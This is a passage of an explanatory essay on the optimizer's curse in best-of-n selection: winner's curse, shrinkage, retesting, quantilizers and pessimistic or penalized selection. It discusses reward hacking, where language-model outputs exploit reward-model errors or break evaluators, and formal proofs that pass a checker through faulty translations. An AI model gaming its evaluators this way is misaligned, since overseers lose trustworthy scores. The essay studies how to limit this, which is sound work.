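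Scientists also spend effort on AI output after receiving it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of requests, for instance to ask for checking or revision. Within the same type of task, follow-ups were more common when the request needed more scientific expertise, so the extra checking falls on the people whose time is hardest to replace.

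Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) describes a gap between what scientists can design or predict and what they can validate.

As the backlog of untested hypotheses grows, scientists depend more on whatever score decides which ideas reach the laboratory, and improving that score becomes more valuable. They are not necessarily choosing worse hypotheses, since someone who picks ten ideas to test from 500 may well test better ones than someone who picks ten from 20. At a reliability of 0.5, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates is worth 2.29. Generating ten times as many raises this to 2.72, but halving the scoring error raises it to 2.90. Reaching 2.90 without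 improving the score would take nearly 30,000 candidates.

The balance between generating and checking candidates differs between fields. Codreanu told Hall that a mathematical proof can be checked with formal rules, whereas a predicted protein function needs a laboratory to build the protein and test it in a living system. Generating more candidates can therefore lead almost directly to more results in mathematics, but in biology it mostly adds to the number waiting to be tested.

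### Comparing winners from searches of different sizes

Organizations often compare teams by their best results, which is unfair if the teams generated different numbers of candidates, even when they all use the same test. Suppose team A writes ten scripts by hand with an average true success rate of 63%, and team B has a model write 1,000 with an average of 60%. The true rates in each set have a standard deviation of 2 points, and both teams test each script on 600 customers. On average, team A's top-scoring script will score 67.4% and team B's 69.2%, but their true success rates will be 65.2% and 64.6%. The company would adopt team B's script, which is worse, and might also conclude that it no longer needs team A.

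Rewarding teams for their winning scores makes this worse. A team that can make 1,000 measurements would maximize its winning score by testing 1,000 scripts once each, even though that plan produces the worst winner of the four in the table above.

To compare winning scores, a reader needs to know at least how many candidates each was chosen from, how many of those were distinct, and how accurately each team scored them. With this information, a winning score need not be less informative because it came from many candidates. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, studied whether the highest results from a larger sample are more or less informative to a decision-maker than the same amount of randomly chosen data. They are more informative if the noise is normal. For instance, the highest of 100 readings of the same quantity has a standard deviation of 0.43,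 compared with 1 for a single reading, so someone who knows there were 100 readings can subtract the average error of 2.51 and get a more precise estimate. With power-law errors, whose maximum is hard to predict, knowing the number of readings helps much less.

When an organization picks the best of its teams' winners, its n is the total number of candidates across all teams. If 20 teams each generate 50 candidates and managers adopt the highest-scoring winner, they have selected from 1,000. The combined number can be too large even if each team keeps to a sensible limit. Suppose all 20 teams share an evaluator that one candidate in 10,000 breaks, and each stops at 900 candidates, the best number for a single team. Each team's winner is worth 2.07 on average. But there is an 83% chance that at least one of the 18,000 candidates breaks the evaluator, and that candidate would outscore every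 genuine one. The overall winner would be worth only about 0.47 on average, so the managers would do better to pick one team's winner at random.

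## Ways to correct or limit the error, and what each achieves

Remedies address different errors. Rerunning the company's trial on new customers averages out luck, but the script that sends people in circles still gets 20 points it doesn't deserve. Some remedies correct the winner's score without changing which candidate wins.

| Remedy | Effect on sampling noise | Effect on standing discrepancy | Effect on the choice |
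|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking scores | removes the average bias | little, without a check against true values | usually none |
| Fresh data from the same measure | averages it out | none | better, if used on a shortlist |
| A measure closer to the goal | depends on the amount of data | reduces it | better |
| Softer selection | limits it | limits it | gives up some gain when scores are good |
| Penalties for unusual outputs | none | reduces the part that unusual outputs cause | better if unusual outputs are usually bad |
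| Capped scores | limits the largest errors | limits the largest errors | loses exceptional candidates |
| Exact checkers | no noise to remove | none left in the property checked | correct for that property |

### Shrinking the winner's score

For normally distributed true values and errors, the earlier split V = r·S + U also supplies a correction. The remainder U averages zero at every score, so the best estimate of a candidate's true value is r times its score, counted from the average candidate. If the average is μ, then

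corrected score = μ + r·(score − μ).

The best-scoring of a thousand scripts scores 69.2% on average. With μ = 60 and r = 0.5, the correction lowers this to 64.6%, which is the average true value of such scripts. The correction works for any number of candidates, because the top scorer's corrected score and true value both average r·m_n·σ_S above μ.

The formula doesn't contain n. A larger search gets a larger correction only because its winning score is higher. If two scripts each score 69.2%, and one was the only script tested while the other was the best of a thousand, the estimate is 64.6% for both. A lone script would score that high only about once in 1,700 trials, but when it did, luck would account for just as much of its score.

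A Bayesian starts from a prior distribution of true values and conditions on all the data. Anyone who has seen the scores already knows which is highest, so learning that someone selected the winner adds no information. Many people find this hard to accept. A. P. Dawid discussed it in *Selection paradoxes of Bayesian inference* (1994), and Senn (2008) calls his analysis "penetrating but also rather disturbing".

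A frequentist instead asks how large the procedure's average error is when the true values are fixed, and that error depends on the number of scripts, n. If all the scripts are equally good, the frequentist should subtract m_n·σ_X, which is 3.1 points for ten scripts and 6.5 for a thousand. If the scripts differ in quality, the right correction also depends on the unknown differences between their true values.

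A Bayesian can ignore n only if the prior is correct. If the company assumes a reliability of 0.6 when it is actually 0.5, the corrected winning score is still too high by 0.1·m_n·σ_S, which is 0.4 points with ten scripts and 1.4 with a million. Someone who claims no prior opinion, and so treats all true values as equally likely, in effect sets the reliability r to 1 and gets no correction.

In practice the company has to learn the prior from the scores, so the other candidates' scores affect the estimate for the selected one. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, considers ten treatments. If the prior is fully specified, results for one treatment carry no information about the rest. If the prior's unknown features are given a prior of their own, each treatment's results become informative about the others, which partly restores the frequentist intuition that selection matters.

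Berman and colleagues test a simpler version, called empirical Bayes, which estimates the spread of true values from the data. They warn that this estimate is noisy when there are few options, and that shrinkage can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest.

Shrinkage improves the choice when some scores are more reliable than others, but leaves the ranking unchanged if all are equally reliable. Suppose the faulty trials that ended after six customers occur among scripts whose true rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A score of 100% from six customers has a reliability of about 0.01, so it shrinks to 60.4%. A score of 66% from 600 customers shrinks only to 63%, so it ranks higher after shrinkage.

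Standing discrepancies are harder to correct for because they look like real differences between candidates. Suppose true values, sampling noise and discrepancies each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The true reliability is one third, but a company that subtracts only the noise will estimate it as two thirds. The best of a thousand scripts then scores 71.2% on average, and the correction lowers this to 67.5%. Its true success rate averages 63.7%, so half of the overestimate remains. To estimate the reliability correctly, the company could phone the customers of a random sample of scripts and measure how strongly true success rises with the score.

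### Choosing below the top when errors are heavy-tailed

Under the normal model, the expected true value rises steadily with the score, so the top scorer is always the best choice. With heavy-tailed errors, the expected true value doesn't always rise with the score, so the top scorer may not be the best choice. The table shows the expected true value at each score for the earlier example with standard normal true values and power-law errors (α = 3).

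| Score above average | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 2.5 | 1.43 |
| 3.5 | 1.12 |
| 6.5 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.19 |

Someone who knew both distributions would skip the highest scores and pick a candidate scoring about 2.5 above average. There are plenty of those among 10,000 candidates, and the one picked would have a true value of about 1.4. The top scorer typically scores around 28 but has a true value of only 0.17. A normal model with the correct variances would estimate its true value at about 16.

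Choosing a candidate below the top score never gives worse results as n grows, but it requires knowing the score above which the expected true value starts to fall. The tail measurements on reward models showed that ordinary samples provide little information about where that happens. Choosing below the top would also be a mistake if the high scores came from exceptional candidates.

### Fresh data and retested shortlists

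An independent second trial gives an estimate of the winner's true value that is free of bias from sampling noise. It can also improve the choice if the company retests several leading candidates instead of one.

With the earlier budget of 1,000 measurements on 60 customers each, the best single-stage plan tested 50 scripts 20 times each, and its winner was truly 1.84 standard deviations better than the average script. The company could instead measure 100 scripts five times each, keep the ten with the highest scores, and measure each of those another 50 times. The script that scores best in the second round is about 2.15 standard deviations better than average, which raises the real success rate from 63.7% to 64.3% for the same number of customers. Five measurements are enough to discard weak scripts, so more of the budget can go to scripts that have a chance of winning.

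The second-round score is still about 0.6 points too high because the company again picked the highest score, this time from ten candidates. To get an unbiased figure, the company would have to test the winner on a third set of customers or apply shrinkage to its score.

When no new data are available, analysts can split what they have, choosing the winner on one half and estimating its value on the other. Cross-fitting also swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Both methods make the choice less reliable if the company adopts the winner from half the data. Suppose two scripts truly solve 60% and 62% of problems and the company has tested each on 600 customers. Using all the data, it picks the worse one 24% of the time and loses 0.48 percentage points on average. Choosing on half the data raises these figures to 31% and 0.62 percentage points. Hu and Tang's select-then-confirm rule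 had the same kind of drawback.

Berman and colleagues compared such corrections in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. They measured the gap between the options in standard deviations of individual outcomes. For gaps of up to 0.5, cross-fitting was the best way to remove bias from the chosen option's estimated value. For gaps of 0.8 or more, the uncorrected winner was good enough for every purpose because the better option usually won.

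They also simulated experiments modelled on Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform, with 5,700 visitors divided among two to ten versions, 82% of which had no effect. With few versions, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the smallest squared error. With more versions, bootstrap corrections, which estimate the bias by resampling the data, had smaller squared error than shrinkage.

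Picking the candidate with the highest average on the full data gave the best choice in every setting. The practical advice is therefore to choose with all the data and correct only the estimate. But corrections make the estimate more variable, so a firm running a champion-challenger test may no longer be able to detect a real improvement.

### Why splitting the data does not fix a biased predictor

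In an A/B test, the average outcome of each version is an unbiased estimate, so re-estimating the winner's outcome on independent data removes the selection error. Independent data may not be enough when the estimate comes from a predictive model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study the common practice of using a model to choose decisions and then a model to estimate how well they would have worked. The estimate is off by the evaluating model's average error on the chosen decisions. Training that model on separate data makes its random errors independent of the choice, but both models can still share a systematic error.

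One of their examples has no noise. The benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose, up to a critical dose, and then falls steeply to zero at the maximum. If the critical dose is 99% of the maximum and the peak benefit is 100, a straight line fitted to unlimited data from randomly assigned doses has a typical error of only about 6. Choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit selects the maximum, where the line predicts 99.5 but the true benefit is zero. Fitting to any other half of the data would give the same line.

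A more flexible model can fail too. Suppose nearly all refugees in past data went to city B, and their prospects depend on a personal characteristic but not on the city. It is then hard to tell from the data whether the characteristic matters in both cities or only in city B. Regularization, which keeps a model's coefficients small to stop it from fitting noise, splits the effect evenly between a coefficient for both cities and one for city B alone. As a result, the model wrongly predicts that some people would do better in city A, and it makes the same error on every fresh sample of moderate size.

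Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement on historical data. All but two used a model to evaluate the decision, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the decision and to evaluate it. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data.

A simulation of refugee placement in 43 American locations shows how large the false gains can be. Its outcomes were constructed so that no placement policy could beat random assignment, yet model-based evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real placement algorithms range from 22% to 75%.

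This doesn't prove that the estimated gains were false. After seeing the critique, one of the teams behind those estimates developed a model-free evaluation to establish its gains rigorously. Such methods use only past cases where the actual placement matched the proposed one, and give more weight to placements that were unlikely. They are unbiased if the placement probabilities are known, but with 43 locations few cases match, so the estimates are very noisy.

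A second reward model trained on the other half of the same human ratings is a weak check on the first. If the raters preferred long answers, both models will probably overrate length. The chemists' second docking method worked better because its errors were different from the first method's.

### Quantilizers

If nobody can remove the error, the chooser can still limit how strongly selection favours it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple way to do this in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. Its abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), uses the motivating example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

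A quantilizer ranks outputs by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. Every output in that group becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the generator, and all others become impossible. For any harm that is never negative, whether or not the score reflects it, this gives

expected harm of the chosen output ≤ (expected harm of an ordinary output) / q.

With q at 1%, selection can multiply the average harm by at most 100, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how harmful the generator's ordinary outputs are. If they do $1 of damage on average, the average after selection is at most $100. But if one in a million would be a disaster, the chance of selecting a disastrous one could be as high as one in 10,000.

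In the example where one candidate in 10,000 breaks the evaluator, a quantilizer with q at 1% picks such a candidate 1% of the time, and its choice is worth 1.87 on average. With q at 0.1%, it picks one 10% of the time, but its choice is worth 2.16 on average, slightly more than the 2.07 that ordinary selection achieves at its best n of about 900. With 100,000 candidates, drawing from the top 0.1% still yields about 2.16, whereas the highest-scoring candidate would be worth almost nothing. Setting q well requires some idea of how often the evaluator fails.

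### Tuning selection to the turning point

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the point at which true reward starts to fall. They convert each score to its percentile u among the generator's outputs. The best of n outputs lies below u with probability uⁿ, so its percentile has density n·u^(n−1). If outputs at percentile u have an average true reward of t(u), the winner's average is the integral of t(u)·n·u^(n−1). It peaks or bottoms out where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

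∫ t(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation using a sample of outputs with known scores and true rewards. Suppose an output's true reward equals its score percentile (from 0 to 1) up to 0.95 and is zero above that. The average true reward is then 0.45 for a single output, 0.62 for the highest-scoring of four and 0.32 for the highest-scoring of twenty. The average peaks at four, so HedgeTune would stop there.

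Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make that point easy to find. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose an output is worth 1 if it falls between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average rises from 0.30 for one output to 0.39 for the best of two, falls to 0.03 for the best of twenty, then rises to 0.63 for the best of a thousand. The result does hold for best-of-n if t(u) itself has at most one turning point. Evaluator bugs that add a fixed bonus violate that condition, which is why the winner's true value recovered in the earlier example.

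HedgeTune can also use the equation to set λ in soft best-of-n, which picks each output with probability proportional to e^(λ·score) and was also tested in the robot experiment. It can likewise set the average number of candidates in Best-of-Poisson, a new method that draws the number at random before each selection. Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, with only one parameter to tune.

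In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries and made the proxy wrong about the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection gave roughly 10% more true reward than picking the top-scoring candidate. They also trained small proxy models on the preferences of a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done. Tuning again stopped at or near the peak in true reward. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

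The main limitation is that calibration requires true rewards at least once. The calibration sample must also be large enough to include outputs from the top of the ranking, such as the top 0.1% when n is a thousand. Yano and colleagues' early-stopping rule doesn't need true rewards, but it assumes that scores are normally distributed.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what any selection method can guarantee when the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs is ε. The answer depends on coverage, C, which measures how rare good outputs are. If they make up 1% of what the generator writes, C is 100. For C of at least 16, every method can fall short of the ideal by as much as

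¼·√C·ε.

With C at 100 and ε at 0.05, that is 0.125. This is because the average error can be small even when the error in a rare group is large. If the scorer is off by 0.5 on one output in a hundred and exact on the rest, ε is only 0.05.

If a selection method makes each output w times as likely as before, where w varies by output, its average error is at most ε times the square root of the average of w² over ordinary outputs. For a quantilizer, that square root is √(1/q), or 10 when q is 1%. For best-of-n, it is n/√(2n − 1), which is about 22 for a thousand candidates and keeps growing with n.

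Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of w² minus one. It generates candidates and accepts each one with a probability that rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The penalty's strength sets a limit beyond which more candidates make no difference. Huang and colleagues prove that the method attains the best possible guarantee in their framework and that its performance doesn't decline as n grows. Best-of-n can match it only with a well-chosen n and under a stricter coverage condition.

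On the GSM8K mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method levelled off. In several settings the pessimistic method also reached a higher peak than best-of-n. However, the later caution paper, which shares an author with the pessimistic method's paper, describes the method as too conservative and says it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-tuned n. The theoretical comparison is also unsettled, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses different assumptions to re-examine the claim that best-of-n is suboptimal.

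### Adjusting to each prompt

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) vary the degree of pessimism from prompt to prompt. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and they call a distribution heavy-tailed if many answers score close to 1. The term means something different in the theorems on catastrophic Goodhart.

The algorithm takes the K highest scores, applies the Hill estimator to their distances from 1, and obtains an index κ that is large when many scores crowd near the maximum. It then computes a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value, and picks each answer with a probability proportional to

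[1 + (a − 1)·score/λ]^(1/(a − 1)).

When a is close to 1, this is the exponential weighting of soft best-of-n. When a = 2, it is the linear weighting of the pessimistic method. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weighting, and 1.8 times as likely under linear weighting.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 answers per question. They report that it was more accurate than the pessimistic method and did not decline as best-of-n did. They add that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and that the formula for a is a heuristic.

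A more basic problem is that κ describes the scores, not their errors. Many answers may score near the maximum because the scorer overrates weak answers, or because the question is easy and most answers are right. The algorithm becomes more cautious in both cases, but caution is needed only in the first.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The method in Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, changes the scores instead of the selection rule. It rests on the idea that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually sees. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. On an unusual answer the network predicts badly, and its squared error serves as a warning. The adjusted score is

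reward − λ·(prediction error),

and the answer with the highest adjusted score wins. Training needs only prompts and the language model's own answers, without any marks for correctness.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 answers per question. The network was trained only on problems from the GSM8K training set, so the harder MATH-500 problems and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard were new to it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best n and then at 512 answers.

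| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and more than half of it on BigBench-Hard. But on the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so using its scores made selection worse there. The method can't make such a reward model useful. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's representation with that of a random network, GSM8K accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%, so the choice of representation matters.

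Two of their examples suggest where the gains come from. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Resembling a typical answer is a good sign in school mathematics, but it would be a bad one in a search for an unusual proof or a new kind of drug, where the best candidates may be the least familiar. The penalty also doesn't help with errors on ordinary-looking outputs. If many scripts sent customers back to where they started, the network would learn to treat such scripts as normal.

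### Capping scores

A chooser worried about very large errors can cap the score, so that all scores above some level count the same, and choose at random among the candidates that reach the cap. This is almost a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of candidates that reach the cap. In the example with normal true values and power-law errors, a cap that 5% of candidates reach would keep the winner's true value at about 1.25 for any number of candidates. Without the cap, it falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

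If the extreme scores are real, a cap can make the company lose most of the benefit of a search meant to find a rare, enormous success. Suppose scores are accurate and true values follow the earlier power law with α = 1.3. The best of 1,000 candidates is then typically worth about 270. With a cap at 20, about 20 candidates tie for first place, and one picked at random from them is typically worth about 34.

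Scores alone don't show which of these cases applies. Retesting the candidates above the cap is usually better than drawing at random. If a measure with different faults confirms the extreme score, the candidate is probably exceptional.

### Exact checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker has no bugs and the proof adds no unproved assumptions, an accepted proof is correct. The check, like AlphaEvolve's exact scores, then contains no error that selection could favour, so more attempts only raise the chance of finding a proof.

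The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant. A translation might omit a condition, or define a term so that the claim becomes trivial. This matters most when the model writes both the statement and the proof. Suppose one attempt in a thousand contains a faulty translation with an easy proof, while one in a million contains a faithful translation with a correct proof. Among accepted attempts, faulty translations outnumber faithful ones by a thousand to one, and generating more attempts does not change that ratio.

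People can prevent this by settling on the formal statement and reading it carefully before the search begins, so that they have only one statement to check, however many proofs the model attempts. The same approach works for software if someone can write down exactly what a program must do, though a program that meets its specification can still be slow or solve the wrong problem. If a model finds a hundred valid proofs and a reward model picks the one it scores as most insightful, the chosen proof will be valid, but its score for insight will still be subject to the optimizer's curse.
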